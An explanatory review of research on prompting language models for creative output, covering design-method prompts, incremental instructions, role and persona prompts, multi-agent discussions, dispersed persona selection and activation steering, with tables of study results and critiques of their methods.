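Engineers and designers have their own techniques for overcoming what psychologists call fixation, or getting stuck on obvious ideas. TRIZ, which originated in the Soviet Union, resolves conflicts between design goals using principles drawn from patents. SCAMPER is a checklist of operations such as substitute, combine and eliminate. C-K theory has designers move back and forth between what they know and concepts that nobody has yet shown to be possible.

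Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAFix*, turned six such methods into prompts and compared them with plain requests on 81 tasks, including designing an irrigation system and promoting diversity in a university. They ran 25 prompts on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four of the prompts were written specifically for language models. One of these was a plain request with one added instruction to think outside the box, meaning outside conventional categories of ideas. In another type of prompt, which is close to denial prompting, the model lists ideas, sorts them into categories and then looks for ideas outside those categories.

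A program scored each idea's novelty as its distance in meaning from the nearest idea produced by the plain prompts. The table shows this score and the average for the five most novel ideas in each list.

| Prompt | Ideas per list | Mean novelty | Novelty of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, version 1 | 24.2 | 0.468 | 0.586 |
| Plain request, version 2 | 19.2 | 0.474 | 0.571 |
| Best prompt written for models | 23.6 | 0.525 | 0.633 |
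| Best brainstorming version | 30.3 | 0.498 | 0.616 |
| Best TRIZ version | 9.3 | 0.542 | 0.597 |
| Best C-K version | 10.1 | 0.496 | 0.555 |
| SCAMPER | 11.7 | 0.494 | 0.554 |

On a workshop slide, Carichon and colleagues conclude that simple prompts beat C-K, TRIZ and SCAMPER. That holds for C-K and SCAMPER, but one TRIZ version has the highest mean novelty of all 25 prompts. The simple prompts lead on the top five ideas, but their lists are more than twice as long as TRIZ's. The best five of 24 ideas will usually beat the best five of nine, even if the ideas are no better on average. The plain requests benefit from the same effect.

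The results suggest that the formal methods gained little from their complexity. Different versions of the same method often scored further apart than different methods did, and one version of design thinking, a method centred on users' needs, scored below both plain requests. Carichon and colleagues suspect that the gains come from explicit cues such as "wild" or "unconventional". The best brainstorming prompt contains several of them.

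The formal methods may also have been at a disadvantage, because people normally work through them in several rounds but each model had only one prompt. No person rated the ideas, and the experiment had no direct measure of usefulness. The five models' ideas also remained similar to each other whatever the prompt.

### Requirements that arrive one at a time

Denial prompting and differentiated search both work in steps, using the model's earlier answers to help push it towards something new. In creative writing, though, working in steps can do harm. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, gave six open-weight models 160 short-story tasks, each in two versions. In one, the model received all the requirements at once. In the other, it received them one by one over 5 to 9 turns and wrote or revised the story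 after each. The researchers scored only the final story.

One task was about an android who believes she is the last human alive. The third message asked for the story in the second person, the fifth revealed that a broken memory chip explains her belief, and the sixth asked for an ending in which she opens a room full of sleeping children. A model given all of this at the start could plant hints about the chip in the opening paragraph, but one that was told about the chip in the fifth turn had to work it into a story it had already written four times.

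The main measure, Creative Integrity, is

$$CI = A \times \frac{S-1}{4},$$

where $A$ is the share of requirements that the story meets, from 0 to 1, and $S$ is a rating of structure and coherence from 1 to 5. Despite its name, it doesn't include originality. Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, did almost all of the scoring.

The average score fell from 0.488 when the models got all the requirements at once to 0.347 when they got them in steps, so they kept 71.2% of the original score. They met fewer requirements (74% instead of 85%), and the rating for structure fell from 3.23 to 2.76. Forgotten requirements don't explain the whole loss, because among the 180 pairs of stories that met the same share of requirements, the stories written in steps were still less coherent. Google's Gemma 4 12B kept 88% of its score, while IBM's Granite 4 H Tiny kept 45%. Three human raters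 who read 50 pairs of stories also preferred the structure of those written with all the requirements at once.

The results for originality are less clear. The model judges rated the stories written in steps slightly higher (2.53 against 2.45), while the human raters tended to rate them lower. But the human raters hardly agreed with each other, so their average is weak evidence.

A likely reason for the difference between bans and story requirements is what the model has to do with its earlier answers. After a ban on for loops, it can discard the old program and write a new one. When GPT-4 has to come up with a different business idea, it only needs to avoid its earlier ones. A story requirement usually applies to a draft that the model has to keep, so the model tends to patch the draft when it would do better to plan the story again. Singh and colleagues suggest this explanation but did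 not test it.

The decline in GPT-4's programs shows the effect of having more bans. It is not evidence against working in steps, because the tested models received all the bans in one prompt. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, kept the number of requirements the same and changed only how they delivered them. Lu and colleagues in fact noticed, while building their dataset, that GPT-4 wrote better programs when it could see the earlier rounds.

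An experiment could test the explanation directly by giving a model five bans and five story requirements, each set both all at once and one at a time. If the explanation is right, the bans should do little or no extra harm when they arrive one at a time. The story requirements should do much less harm if the experimenter tells the model, after the last one, to discard its draft and start again.

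## Giving the model a role: scientist, artist, farmer

A role prompt describes who is supposed to be answering, as when the brick prompt casts the model as a stage designer. Unlike a ban, it doesn't rule out any answers. Psychologists tried giving people roles long before anyone tried it with language models.

### Eccentric poets and rigid librarians

In the 1960s the psychologist Liam Hudson asked some schoolchildren to think of themselves as diligent scientists and others as eccentric artists. The artists did better on a test of divergent thinking. Dumas and Dunbar tested the idea on adults in *The Creative Stereotype Effect* (2016).

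Dumas and Dunbar's 96 participants were American university students of biology, physics, art or theatre. They worked online and had two minutes per object to list uses for ten objects, including a fork, a trumpet and a carrot. One third of them read the instruction "please imagine that you are an eccentric poet", one third read the same instruction with "a rigid librarian", and the rest got no role. Pilot tests had shown that students think of poets as uninhibited and librarians as inflexible, stereotypes that the researchers say they do not share.

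They measured originality with latent semantic analysis, an older method that uses a large body of text to compute distances in meaning. They averaged the distances between each object and its uses, then added up the ten averages.

| Role | Uses for all ten objects | Originality (summed distance) |
|---|---|---|
| Eccentric poet | 92.2 | 8.03 |
| None | 77.9 | 7.63 |
| Rigid librarian | 60.3 | 7.16 |

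All three differences in originality were statistically significant. For the number of uses, only the gap between poets and librarians was significant. The students' subjects made no difference.

In a second study, 105 psychology students played both roles, with five objects in each. They listed an average of 34.9 uses as poets and 27.5 as librarians, and scored 3.67 and 3.52 for originality. Dumas and Dunbar describe both effects as large, but the gap in originality is only about a third of a standard deviation.

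Their explanation is that the role removes a constraint, so somebody playing an eccentric poet no longer holds back odd ideas. The design leaves other explanations open. No group was simply asked to be creative, which earlier research had found to work. "Eccentric" also always came with "poet" and "rigid" with "librarian", so either the adjective or the occupation could have caused the effect, as Dumas and Dunbar point out. Nobody rated the quality of the uses.

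### Six roles for language models

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models roles as part of a larger experiment in *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models*. They adapted seven verbal tasks from the TTCT. The models had to find unusual uses for an object, work out the consequences of a strange event, answer "just suppose" questions, respond to an odd situation (such as all books disappearing), solve an everyday problem, improve an object, and write a story from a title such as "The Invisible Elephant". GPT-4 wrote 100 questions for each task, and people checked them.

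The six models were GPT-3.5, two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two sizes of Vicuna (a model built on Llama) and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen. All date from 2023 and are far weaker than today's models. GPT-4 rated every answer for fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration (the amount of detail). The models did best on elaboration and worst on originality.

To check GPT-4's scores, Zhao and colleagues showed 84 pairs of answers to 20 people, who picked the more creative answer in each pair. The rank correlation between their choices and GPT-4's scores was 0.50 on one measure and 0.56 on another, but the calculation is partly circular. The researchers took GPT-4's two scores for each pair, assigned the higher one to the answer people preferred, and compared the result with GPT-4's original scores. If GPT-4 gave one pair of answers 2 and 3 and another pair 4 and 5, the second pair would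 outrank the first whatever people chose, so even random choices would have produced some agreement.

Before testing the roles, the researchers compared a basic prompt, which only stated the task, with three other types. The table shows how those three changed the scores.

| Prompt | What it added | Effect by task | Effect by criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | A description of a creative answer | Higher on every task except unusual uses | Fluency, flexibility and originality up |
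| Chain of thought | A cue to reason step by step | Higher on three of the seven tasks | Fluency up, elaboration slightly up |
| Post-instructive | The same description, sent after a first answer, which the model then revised | Somewhat higher on a few tasks, such as stories; much lower on unusual uses | Originality up, fluency and flexibility down |

Zhao and colleagues suspect that an instruction after the first answer implicitly rejects it, so the model abandons ideas that were already good. Scores on unusual uses fell here, whereas GPT-4's scores on the same kind of task rose after each complaint in the 2023 experiment, though originality rose in both. The scoring may explain the difference. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 gave each answer a single mark for creativity, while here two of the four marks rewarded the number and variety of ideas. GPT-3.5 also had little room to improve on unusual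 uses, since it averaged about 4.9 out of 5 across the four criteria in the main test.

Zhao and colleagues used the system prompt to give the model the role of an engineer, farmer, merchant, scientist, artist or primary school pupil, and asked it to answer in character. The scientist scored highest on all four criteria. The other five roles raised originality compared with no role, but lowered fluency and flexibility, and many lowered the overall score. The paper charts the results without giving the numbers, so the size of the scientist's lead is unclear.

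A role might raise originality but lower flexibility because it narrows the subject matter. A farmer's uses for a brick might all concern fences, troughs and hen houses. Each would surprise a reader who expects a doorstop, but together they would cover fewer kinds of use. In their survey, Shahhosseini and colleagues cite the scientist prompt as evidence that roles can boost originality significantly, but they don't mention the losses that came with the other roles.

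The scientist role scored higher than the artist role, the reverse of Hudson's result with children. But Hudson described his scientists as "diligent" and his artists as "eccentric", while Zhao and colleagues used no such adjectives. They attribute the scientist's higher score to the link between knowledge, education and creativity, but a model has the same knowledge whichever role it plays.

### Why a role might change the answers

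One explanation is that a role selects a region of the training text. A model learns from many kinds of writer, and its answer to a plain prompt blends them all. As a simplified picture, let $k$ stand for a kind of writer, $x$ for the question and $r$ for the role. Then

$$P(y \mid r, x) = \sum_k P(k \mid r, x)\,P(y \mid k, x).$$

The role changes only the weights $P(k \mid r, x)$, that is, how much each kind of writer contributes. Suppose stage designers would suggest using a brick as a counterweight for scenery 30% of the time and everyone else 2% of the time (the numbers are invented). If stage designers have a weight of 1% under the plain prompt, the counterweight has a probability of about 2.3%. If the role prompt raises their weight to 80%, the probability rises to about 24%. The role prompt makes the model more likely to mention a use it could already produce.

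In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) argue that a persona is a sampling cue and transfers no human ability, so it should not matter whether the person described is creative. They expected ordinary people to make better personas than famous innovators, because texts tend to mention the innovators together, which puts them in neighbouring regions.

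To test this, they had GPT-4o propose ten fitness products in each of 99 separate conversations. They repeated this with 99 well-known fitness entrepreneurs as roles, and again with 99 randomly drawn descriptions, such as "a retired politician who has successfully campaigned for library funding". They sorted the ideas by type of exercise, the need they served and the form of the product, which allows 810 combinations. The ideas covered 89 combinations without roles, 164 with the entrepreneurs and 208 with the random descriptions, as many as 99 human participants covered.

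That is good evidence that roles lead a model to different kinds of ideas, although the gap between ordinary and famous people shrank when Deng and colleagues repeated the test with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the test measures how varied the pool of ideas is, and a varied pool can consist of ordinary ideas.

Another explanation is that a role works as an instruction to be unusual, so "eccentric poet" may have much the same effect as "give odd answers". That is a fair reading of roles such as "the most creative person", one of the prompts in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. If roles worked only in this way, a plain request for unusual answers would work as well as any role, and a farmer role would have no effect. But in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the farmer and merchant roles also raised originality.

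In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon and colleagues added personas to a prompt that already asked for creative uses. Five randomly chosen personas raised originality (measured as distance from common uses) from 10.79 to 11.89. The judge's usefulness rating hardly changed, from 4.30 to 4.28. The error margins cover only repeated runs with the same five personas, so another five might have done better or worse.

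Moon and colleagues also controlled for prompt length. They replaced a persona's content words with invented ones, producing a meaningless description of the same length. If this description raised originality as much as a real persona, the gain would come from the extra text and not from the role. The model sometimes copied the invented words into its answers ("shield from *nasnorn* rain"), and the researchers deleted them before scoring because unfamiliar words inflate any measure of distance.

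In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that for models trained on a stronger reasoning model's worked solutions, every role they tried raised scores on reasoning, coding and science questions, whether or not the role matched the subject. They attribute most of the gain to the longer prompt.

The third possibility is that the model acts out a stereotype, including its weaknesses. Performance should then follow the role's reputation, as it did with the poets and librarians. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) reports such a pattern on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects. Averaged across models, scores rose with the persona's level of education, from high school to college to graduate school. But Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, found the effect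 of education inconsistent or negligible on many tasks. Stereotypes also don't easily explain why Zhao and colleagues' scientist role beat their artist role on originality.

The scientist role's lead may have more to do with how the judge scores answers than with creativity. Hu and colleagues suggest that a science role adds no facts but makes the model structure its answers in a way that model judges score highly. A "scientist" may write longer and more technical answers, and GPT-4 may have rated them as more creative for that reason. Human ratings of the same answers could test this.

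The region and stereotype explanations are hard to separate, because texts about farmers include clichés about farmers. Under the region explanation, the role should change the subject matter of the answers, while under the stereotype explanation it should change their quality. An experimenter could distinguish them by swapping the adjectives between Dumas and Dunbar's roles and adding a role with no reputation for creativity either way.

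| Role | If it selects a region of text | If it is an instruction to be unusual | If it is a stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eccentric librarian | Ideas about books and archives | As original as the eccentric poet | Between the eccentric poet and the rigid librarian |
| Rigid poet | Ideas about writing and performance | As unoriginal as the rigid librarian | Between the eccentric poet and the rigid librarian |
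| Beekeeper | Ideas about hives and gardens, more original than with no role | No change | Little change |

The experiment would also need a nonsense role of the same length, a plain request for unusual answers, and many responses to each prompt. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine models on 27 tasks with verifiable answers and found that giving the model a name or a favourite colour could lower its accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. An experimenter who compares one wording of "poet" with one wording of "librarian" could easily mistake the effect of such incidental details for the effect of the role.

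### Expert roles and factual accuracy

Users often assign roles hoping to get correct answers, and chatbot makers have encouraged them to. In 2025 researchers at the Wharton School, including Lennart Meincke and Ethan Mollick, tested this on six models with about 500 very hard questions in science, engineering and law. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports that expert roles did not consistently improve accuracy, and that it made little difference whether the expert's field matched the question. Telling the model to answer like a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six models. When the expert's field didn't match the question, models sometimes declined to answer because they lacked the expertise, occasionally in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

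Other tests also found no dependable gain from roles, but they differ on how much harm roles do. Hu and colleagues found that even a very short expert role lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one lowered it to 66.3%. In one example, a model correctly worked out the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but miscounted the outcomes when given a mathematician's role. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found less harm. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks.

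In the simplified picture above, roles do little for accuracy because the question itself already narrows down who might be writing. A graduate-level physics question puts most of the weight on people who write about physics, so adding "you are a physicist" changes little. "List uses for a brick" could come from anyone, so a role can shift the weights much more. The role of a toddler can still hurt accuracy on the physics question, because it shifts weight towards people who would get the answer wrong.

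The scoring also matters. A model's originality score rises when it moves away from its usual answer, but its accuracy score falls if that answer was right, as it usually was for the models Hu and colleagues tested on MMLU. So a role that only moves the model away from its usual answers would raise originality and lower accuracy.

Hu and colleagues offer a different explanation. Models learn facts in pretraining, by predicting large amounts of text, and learn tone, format and obedience to instructions in a later stage. A role draws on what they learned in the later stage and may interfere with recalling facts. This fits the finding that longer roles lowered MMLU scores more but helped more on some tasks where format and style matter. On a set of open questions, where a model scored the answers out of 10, long expert roles improved writing and role-play but lowered coding scores by 0.65 points.

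Giving a model an expert role can improve some qualities of its answers and worsen others, leaving the average almost unchanged. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions with and without expert roles, and another model rated the answers on six qualities from 1 to 5. With the best method of choosing a role, depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, but clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. The overall average was 4.38 with the role and 4.39 without. Roles helped most with requests for advice, especially in medicine and psychology, and made answers worse when the user wanted a concept explained.

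Usefulness is the other half of creativity, and when it depends on facts, a role probably affects it the way it affects accuracy. Random personas barely reduced usefulness in the test by Moon and colleagues, but judging whether a brick can serve as a counterweight takes no expertise. For a new drug or a bridge design, a role that makes the model's ideas more original could also make them wrong more often. Zhao and colleagues did not measure usefulness, so the high scores of their scientist role don't show whether its ideas would work.

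## Several roles at once: discussions and sets of personas

A model given the role of a farmer may suggest surprising uses for a brick, all of them on a farm. Giving the model several roles is an obvious way to widen the range of answers. The roles can talk to each other, or each can answer alone and the experimenter can pool the answers. Researchers have also tried blending roles inside the model, without any role prompt.

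### A discussion among four copies

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Discussion*, set up group discussions among four copies of GPT-3.5. (They are not the Lu and colleagues who developed denial prompting.) Each copy is a separate conversation with the same model, and software passes messages between them. GPT-4 wrote many of the copies' roles, such as Visionary Millionaire, Futurist and Environmentalist, each with a speciality and a short mission. Other roles came from Six Thinking Hats, a method where each coloured hat stands for a way of thinking, such as red for emotion.

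A discussion lasts five rounds. In the first (initiation), the software tells each copy that it is in a group discussion with teammates and gives it the task. In the middle rounds, each copy receives what the other three wrote in the previous round, and the prompt encourages it to build on their ideas and add its own. In the last round (convergence), the prompt asks for a final list of creative answers. At the start of every round, the software reminds each copy of its role and asks it to announce that role.

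The researchers used the AUT and three other tests. Instances involves naming things that fit a description, such as round things. Similarities involves describing how two things are alike, such as a book and a magazine. The Scientific Creativity Test includes tasks such as improving a bicycle. GPT-4 wrote 30 extra items for each test.

They compared the discussion with a single copy that answered once and with LLM Debate, an earlier method in which several copies check each other's answers for correctness over several rounds. GPT-3.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and 42 people rated a sample of them on the same scale. The table shows the originality ratings.

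| Test | Single copy, model judge | Debate, model judge | Discussion, model judge | Single copy, people | Debate, people | Discussion, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUT | 3.47 | 3.73 | 4.44 | 2.50 | 3.80 | 3.84 |
| Instances | 2.46 | 2.61 | 3.65 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 3.46 |
| Similarities | 2.66 | 2.81 | 3.29 | 1.97 | 1.90 | 2.96 |
| Scientific | 3.18 | 3.52 | 3.95 | 2.20 | 3.00 | 2.95 |

The discussion scored higher than the single copy on every test, with both human and model raters. The model judge also rated it above the debate on every test, but people rated the two about equally on the AUT and the scientific test. The debate had no roles and no instruction to build on others' ideas, so on those two tests the gain over the single copy may come from several rounds of reading and rewriting alone.

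The comparison with the single copy is also uneven, because the discussion uses twenty replies (four copies times five rounds) and the single copy gives one. It would be fairer to compare the discussion with one copy that revises its list several times, or with twenty separate lists from which somebody picks the best ideas. On the AUT, the researchers did include a method in which one model brainstorms and then selects ideas against criteria. It scored 3.84 with the model judge, between the single copy and the discussion.

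Lu and colleagues also tried the roles without the discussion prompts and the discussion prompts without the roles. Each part alone beat both the single copy and the debate. The full version scored best on only four of the eight measures, which were originality and elaboration on each of four tests, so the effects of the two parts seem to overlap a good deal. Adding rounds raised originality and lowered elaboration.

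Nobody rated usefulness. The definition of originality required answers to be relevant, but one example suggests that raters didn't always apply this requirement. When asked for one way a donkey and a horse are alike, the model suggested that both might accompany people into space. GPT-3.5 gave this answer 1 out of 5 for elaboration, while ten people gave it an average of 3.88. The researchers suspect that people favour longer answers, which would raise the scores of any method that makes the model write more.

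### What separate copies add

A single model can play all the roles in one conversation, which is much cheaper. *Structured Creativity Methods for Multi-Agent LLMs*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this with three methods that people use in groups. In Brainwriting, participants write down ideas silently, pass their sheets on and build on what they receive. In the Disney Method, they take the roles of dreamer, realist and critic in turn. The Double Diamond, a design process, widens and then narrows the search twice, first to find the right problem and then to solve it.

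The experiment ran each method with four separate model instances and again with one instance simulating every role. Two baselines brought the total to eight conditions. Three models worked on five applied tasks under each condition, and five model judges rated the results for originality and usefulness.

Brainwriting with four instances had the highest originality, and a single instance simulating it achieved roughly 70% of the gain. Neither the Disney Method nor the Double Diamond improved originality significantly, even with four instances. The paper concludes that building on others' ideas matters more than the number of instances.

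The experiment was small, though. Its 600 ratings cover eight conditions, three models, five tasks and five judges, so each model produced one output per task in each condition, or 15 outputs per condition. By the sample-size formula for the pressure experiment, 15 outputs per group are enough to reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation. Comparing the same model and task across methods makes the test somewhat more sensitive, but it would still be very hard to distinguish 70% of the gain from, say, 90%. For the same reason, the paper's finding of no significant difference in usefulness is weak evidence that there was none.

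One thing that separate copies change is what each role can see. When one instance plays the roles in turn, the second role's first ideas $y_2$ come from

$$P(y_2 \mid x, r_1, y_1, r_2),$$

where $x$ is the task, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the roles and $y_1$ is the first role's list. A separate copy draws its first ideas from $P(y_2 \mid x, r_2)$. The first list can help, by ruling out ideas that someone has already had, or hurt, by pulling the second role towards the same subject.

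*LLM Review* (2026) argues that interaction between copies of a model often hurts their creativity. It proposes Blind Peer Review, which restricts how much of each other's work the copies see, and tests it on science fiction writing. The method beat the others compared, and small models that used it outscored larger models working alone. On this view, more interaction doesn't in itself make the copies more creative, and the important choice is what information to pass between them.

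Hu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), are more positive about teams of models. They collected 4,541 ideas from models for six problem-solving tasks and found that teams outperformed single models. But their headline advantage of 1.5 standard deviations is over human teams, so it doesn't measure what the extra copies contribute.

### Choosing personas that are far apart

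Several personas can also answer separately, without a discussion. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, the study that also retested the 2023 complaints, Moon and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B answer as five personas, each in its own conversation, and pooled the answers. They kept the first five uses from each list, which gave 25 uses per object. They also ran the plain prompt, a simple request for creative alternative uses, in five conversations, so both pools came from the same number of draws, unlike in the experiment with group discussions.

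They started with 997 ready-made persona descriptions, each several paragraphs long. One describes a manufacturing manager in Detroit who takes salsa lessons. They used embeddings of the descriptions to measure the distance between two personas, just as they used embeddings of ideas to measure the distance between ideas.

There are two reasonable ways to pick five of them. Coverage means choosing five that represent the whole collection, so that about 90% of the descriptions lie close to at least one of the five. Dispersion means choosing five that are as far from each other as possible. As an invented example, suppose that eight personas lie on a line at 0, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 12, and we want two. Choosing for coverage gives 4 and 8, because six of the eight personas are within one unit of one of them. Choosing for dispersion gives the two outliers, 0 and 12.

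Dispersion follows the max-min rule:

$$S^{*} = \arg\max_{S \subseteq P,\; |S| = k} \;\; \min_{p,\,q \in S,\; p \neq q} d(p, q)$$

Here $P$ is the collection, $k$ is 5 and $d$ is the distance between two descriptions. Each set of five has ten pairs, and the rule picks the set whose closest pair is farthest apart. A rule based on the average distance could accept two nearly identical personas if the other three were distant enough.

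The closest pair was 13.7 apart in a random set of five and 21.0 apart in a set chosen by the max-min rule. In the corresponding coverage set, the closest pair was only 10.5 apart, because most of the descriptions are clustered in the middle.

Selection can only use personas that already exist, so Moon and colleagues also generated new ones in two ways. One, a random sampling procedure, wrote new personas or rewrote single paragraphs of old ones, giving every region of the space equal attention. It expanded the collection to 8,553 personas and raised the share of occupied regions from 62% to 97%. But the most dispersed five were still only 21.0 apart, so the new personas filled gaps without extending the collection's outer edge.

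The other way, which they call evolution, aims for the edge directly and works in a loop:

1. The program draws five personas at random and keeps the one farthest from its nearest neighbour and the one in the least crowded region.
2. A language model criticises each of these, for example by asking for more unusual traits, and then rewrites it.
3. A check makes sure that the new version still covers required details such as age, job and speaking style.
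4. The new persona joins the collection if it is clearly more isolated than its parent and in a clearly less crowded region, or if it is among the top quarter of the collection on both counts.

The collection grew to 1,869 personas, and the five most dispersed were 24.4 apart. One evolved persona is a retired Latvian lieutenant colonel who grows rare orchids, plans his flower beds on topographic maps and secretly enjoys soap operas. The loop did not use any answers to the AUT, so the same personas can serve for any task.

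### How much the distance helped

The table gives the results for seven everyday objects. Diversity is the size of the region that the pooled ideas span after their embeddings are reduced to five dimensions. Originality (distance from common uses) and the model judge's ratings of usefulness and overall creativity are the same measures as in the retest of the complaints.

| Condition | Diversity | Originality | Usefulness | Overall creativity |
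|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.42 | 10.79 | 4.30 | 2.72 |
| Plain request with a "step back" | 2.03 | 12.86 | 4.30 | 2.95 |
| Five random personas | 1.54 | 11.89 | 4.28 | 2.96 |
| Five typical personas | 1.63 | 11.96 | 4.24 | 2.99 |
| Five dispersed personas from the collection | 1.96 | 12.00 | 4.23 | 2.92 |
| Five evolved personas | 2.53 | 13.61 | 4.08 | 3.10 |
| Five personas written for the task | 3.46 | 15.46 | 3.59 | 3.05 |

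Compared with the plain request, the evolved personas raised diversity by 79%, originality by 26% and judged creativity by 14%, and lowered usefulness by 0.22 points. This was a much better trade-off than the ladder of complaints gave. The equal-weight version of Kim and Runco's formula, applied to the judge's separate ratings of originality and usefulness, gives 0.58 for the plain request, 0.62 for the evolved personas and 0.57 for the ladder. Adding the evolved personas to the ladder raised judged creativity from 3.19 to 3.39 and left usefulness at 3.38.

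The 79% depends on the measure, however. With the evolved personas, the mean cosine distance between pairs of ideas, a simpler measure of pool diversity, rose 14%, from 0.188 to 0.214. A few extreme ideas can greatly enlarge the spanned region, and extreme personas are likely to produce some.

Picking personas that are far apart did little by itself. The dispersed set from the original collection gave a more varied pool of ideas than the random set, but the ideas were no more original and the judge rated them slightly less creative. Across 14 ways of choosing personas, the correlation between the spread of the personas and the spread of the answers was 0.40, with a 90% interval from −0.19 to 0.78. The correlation is probably positive, since switching from coverage to dispersion always increased the spread of the answers when everything else stayed the same, but the experiment gives only a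 rough estimate of its strength.

Five personas written for the task did at least as well as the evolved ones on most measures and are far easier to produce. One prompt has a model name five distinct people or professions suited to listing uses for everyday objects, along with the materials, needs or settings each should consider. These personas gave the most varied and original pool in the table but lowered usefulness by 0.71 points. Moon and colleagues object that somebody has to write new personas for every task, while their own set can be reused.

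### Random, typical and nonsense personas

Random personas raised judged creativity from 2.72 to 2.96, a gain of 0.24 points, compared with 0.38 for the evolved personas. Typical personas, taken from the most crowded parts of the collection, did about as well as random ones. So most of the gain on this measure comes from having five personas of some kind, and the search for unusual ones added about 0.14 points.

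Even the 0.24 gain may have little to do with personas. The "step back" prompt, which uses none, tells the model to restate the question in more general terms, answer that, and then return to the original question. It scored 2.95, and its responses were more original than those from random personas by the distance measure. Any prompt that makes the model approach the task less directly may produce a gain of this size.

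Moon and colleagues' "gibberish" condition is the control for prompt length from the previous section, in which invented words replace a persona's content words. It scored higher than the real personas on the distance measures, with an originality of 15.89 against 13.61 for the evolved personas and a diversity of 3.14 against 2.53. The researchers deleted the invented words from the answers before calculating these scores. The judge's separate originality rating was 2.85, slightly above the random personas' 2.78. Usefulness was 4.02, close to the evolved personas' 4.08.

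The nonsense lowered the judge's overall creativity score, however. For the book, the fork and the tin can, the three objects for which the study also had human answers, it scored 2.37, compared with 2.78 for the plain request and 3.03 for the random personas. So length alone doesn't explain why the judge considered the real personas' ideas more creative, and the personas' meaning probably matters. But any strange text in the prompt could produce part of the gain in distance, and a high distance score is poor evidence of a good idea.

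The nonsense is also a flawed control for length. Only 69% of the uses it produced passed the validity check, compared with at least 98% for the plain request and the random personas, and deleting the invented words sometimes left fragments such as "press". A better control would be an ordinary passage of the same length that describes no person, such as the history of a town.

On the same three objects, the typical personas scored 3.07 and the evolved ones 3.11, so the advantage of evolution nearly disappears. The scores are also relative, since the judge ranked batches of uses from all conditions together and each condition's score reflects how high its uses placed. If the scale is linear, a rise from 2.72 to 3.10 means moving from about the 43rd to the 53rd percentile of the pool. A model did all the judging, so the experiment doesn't show that people would notice the difference.

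The results on other tasks were mixed. Personas made practically no difference on the DAT, where the plain prompt scored 89.1, random personas 89.2 and evolved ones 89.5. On five open-ended requests, such as one for a joke about electric vehicles, personas made the answers much less alike, and the mean similarity between answers fell from 0.95 to 0.86 with random personas and to 0.80 with evolved ones. However, the judge's quality rating also fell, from 4.84 to 4.43 and then to 3.48 out of 5. The judge's ratings agreed only weakly with human ratings of quality, but a fall of 1.36 points is large. Some personas may also not suit the request. For example, a user who wants a tip for managing a team may not want it from a Latvian officer who speaks in military metaphors.

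### Merging roles inside the model

Group discussions are slow and take a lot of computation, because every copy has to read what the others wrote. Pai, Wang and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on LLM Discussion, tried in *BILLY* to get the same effect from a single model without any role prompt. They worked with the model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers computes while it processes text.

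They began by finding a direction for each role. They had the model answer questions under system prompts that called for a persona, such as an environmentalist, and under contrasting prompts that did not. A model judge checked which answers really showed the persona. The researchers then averaged the activations over each group of answers and subtracted:

$$v_P = \frac{1}{|D_P^+|}\sum_{x \in D_P^+} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_P^-|}\sum_{x \in D_P^-} a(x)$$

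Here $D_P^+$ contains the answers that show persona $P$, $D_P^-$ contains those that do not, and $a(x)$ is the average activation for answer $x$ at one layer. The vector $v_P$ points from neutral answers towards the persona's answers.

To combine roles, they averaged the arrows, usually four of them, into one arrow $v$. While the model writes an ordinary answer, the software adds this arrow to the activations at layer 20:

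$$a' = a + 2v$$

A role prompt changes only the text that the model reads. It requires no training, and the model's unchanged parameters determine how that text affects its activations.

The experiment used three small open-weight models and compared BILLY with a plain request, LLM Discussion and a multi-role prompt, which asks one model to answer from several professional perspectives at once. GPT-4o mini rated the answers. The table shows originality for Llama 3.1 8B.

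| Test | Plain request | Multi-role prompt | LLM Discussion | BILLY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUT | 3.73 | 4.05 | 4.21 | 4.38 |
| Instances | 2.57 | 3.10 | 3.46 | 4.53 |
| Scientific | 3.65 | 3.54 | 3.24 | 4.48 |
| Similarities | 3.12 | 3.01 | 2.91 | 4.39 |

BILLY also scored highest on all four tests with Qwen 2.5 7B. With Gemma 3 4B, the plain request already averaged between 4.79 and 4.97, which left almost no room for improvement.

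LLM Discussion did less well here than in the 2024 experiment. With Llama and Qwen, it was more original than the plain request in only four of eight comparisons. The multi-role prompt beat LLM Discussion in the other four. Ten thousand questions cost about $25.50 with LLM Discussion, $0.56 with the multi-role prompt and $0.30 with BILLY. An average question took 513 seconds with LLM Discussion, 37 with the multi-role prompt and 19 with BILLY. This is not an exact repeat of the 2024 experiment, because the judge and models differ, but it supports the Brainwriting result that separate copies add rather little.

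Eleven volunteers also rated some of the answers and gave BILLY the highest originality scores on all four tests. They gave 132 scores, or about eleven for each method on each test. On the AUT, BILLY led LLM Discussion by 0.12 points, which is far too small to be meaningful with so few scores. The volunteers didn't rate the multi-role prompt, so BILLY's advantage over role prompts was measured only by the model judge.

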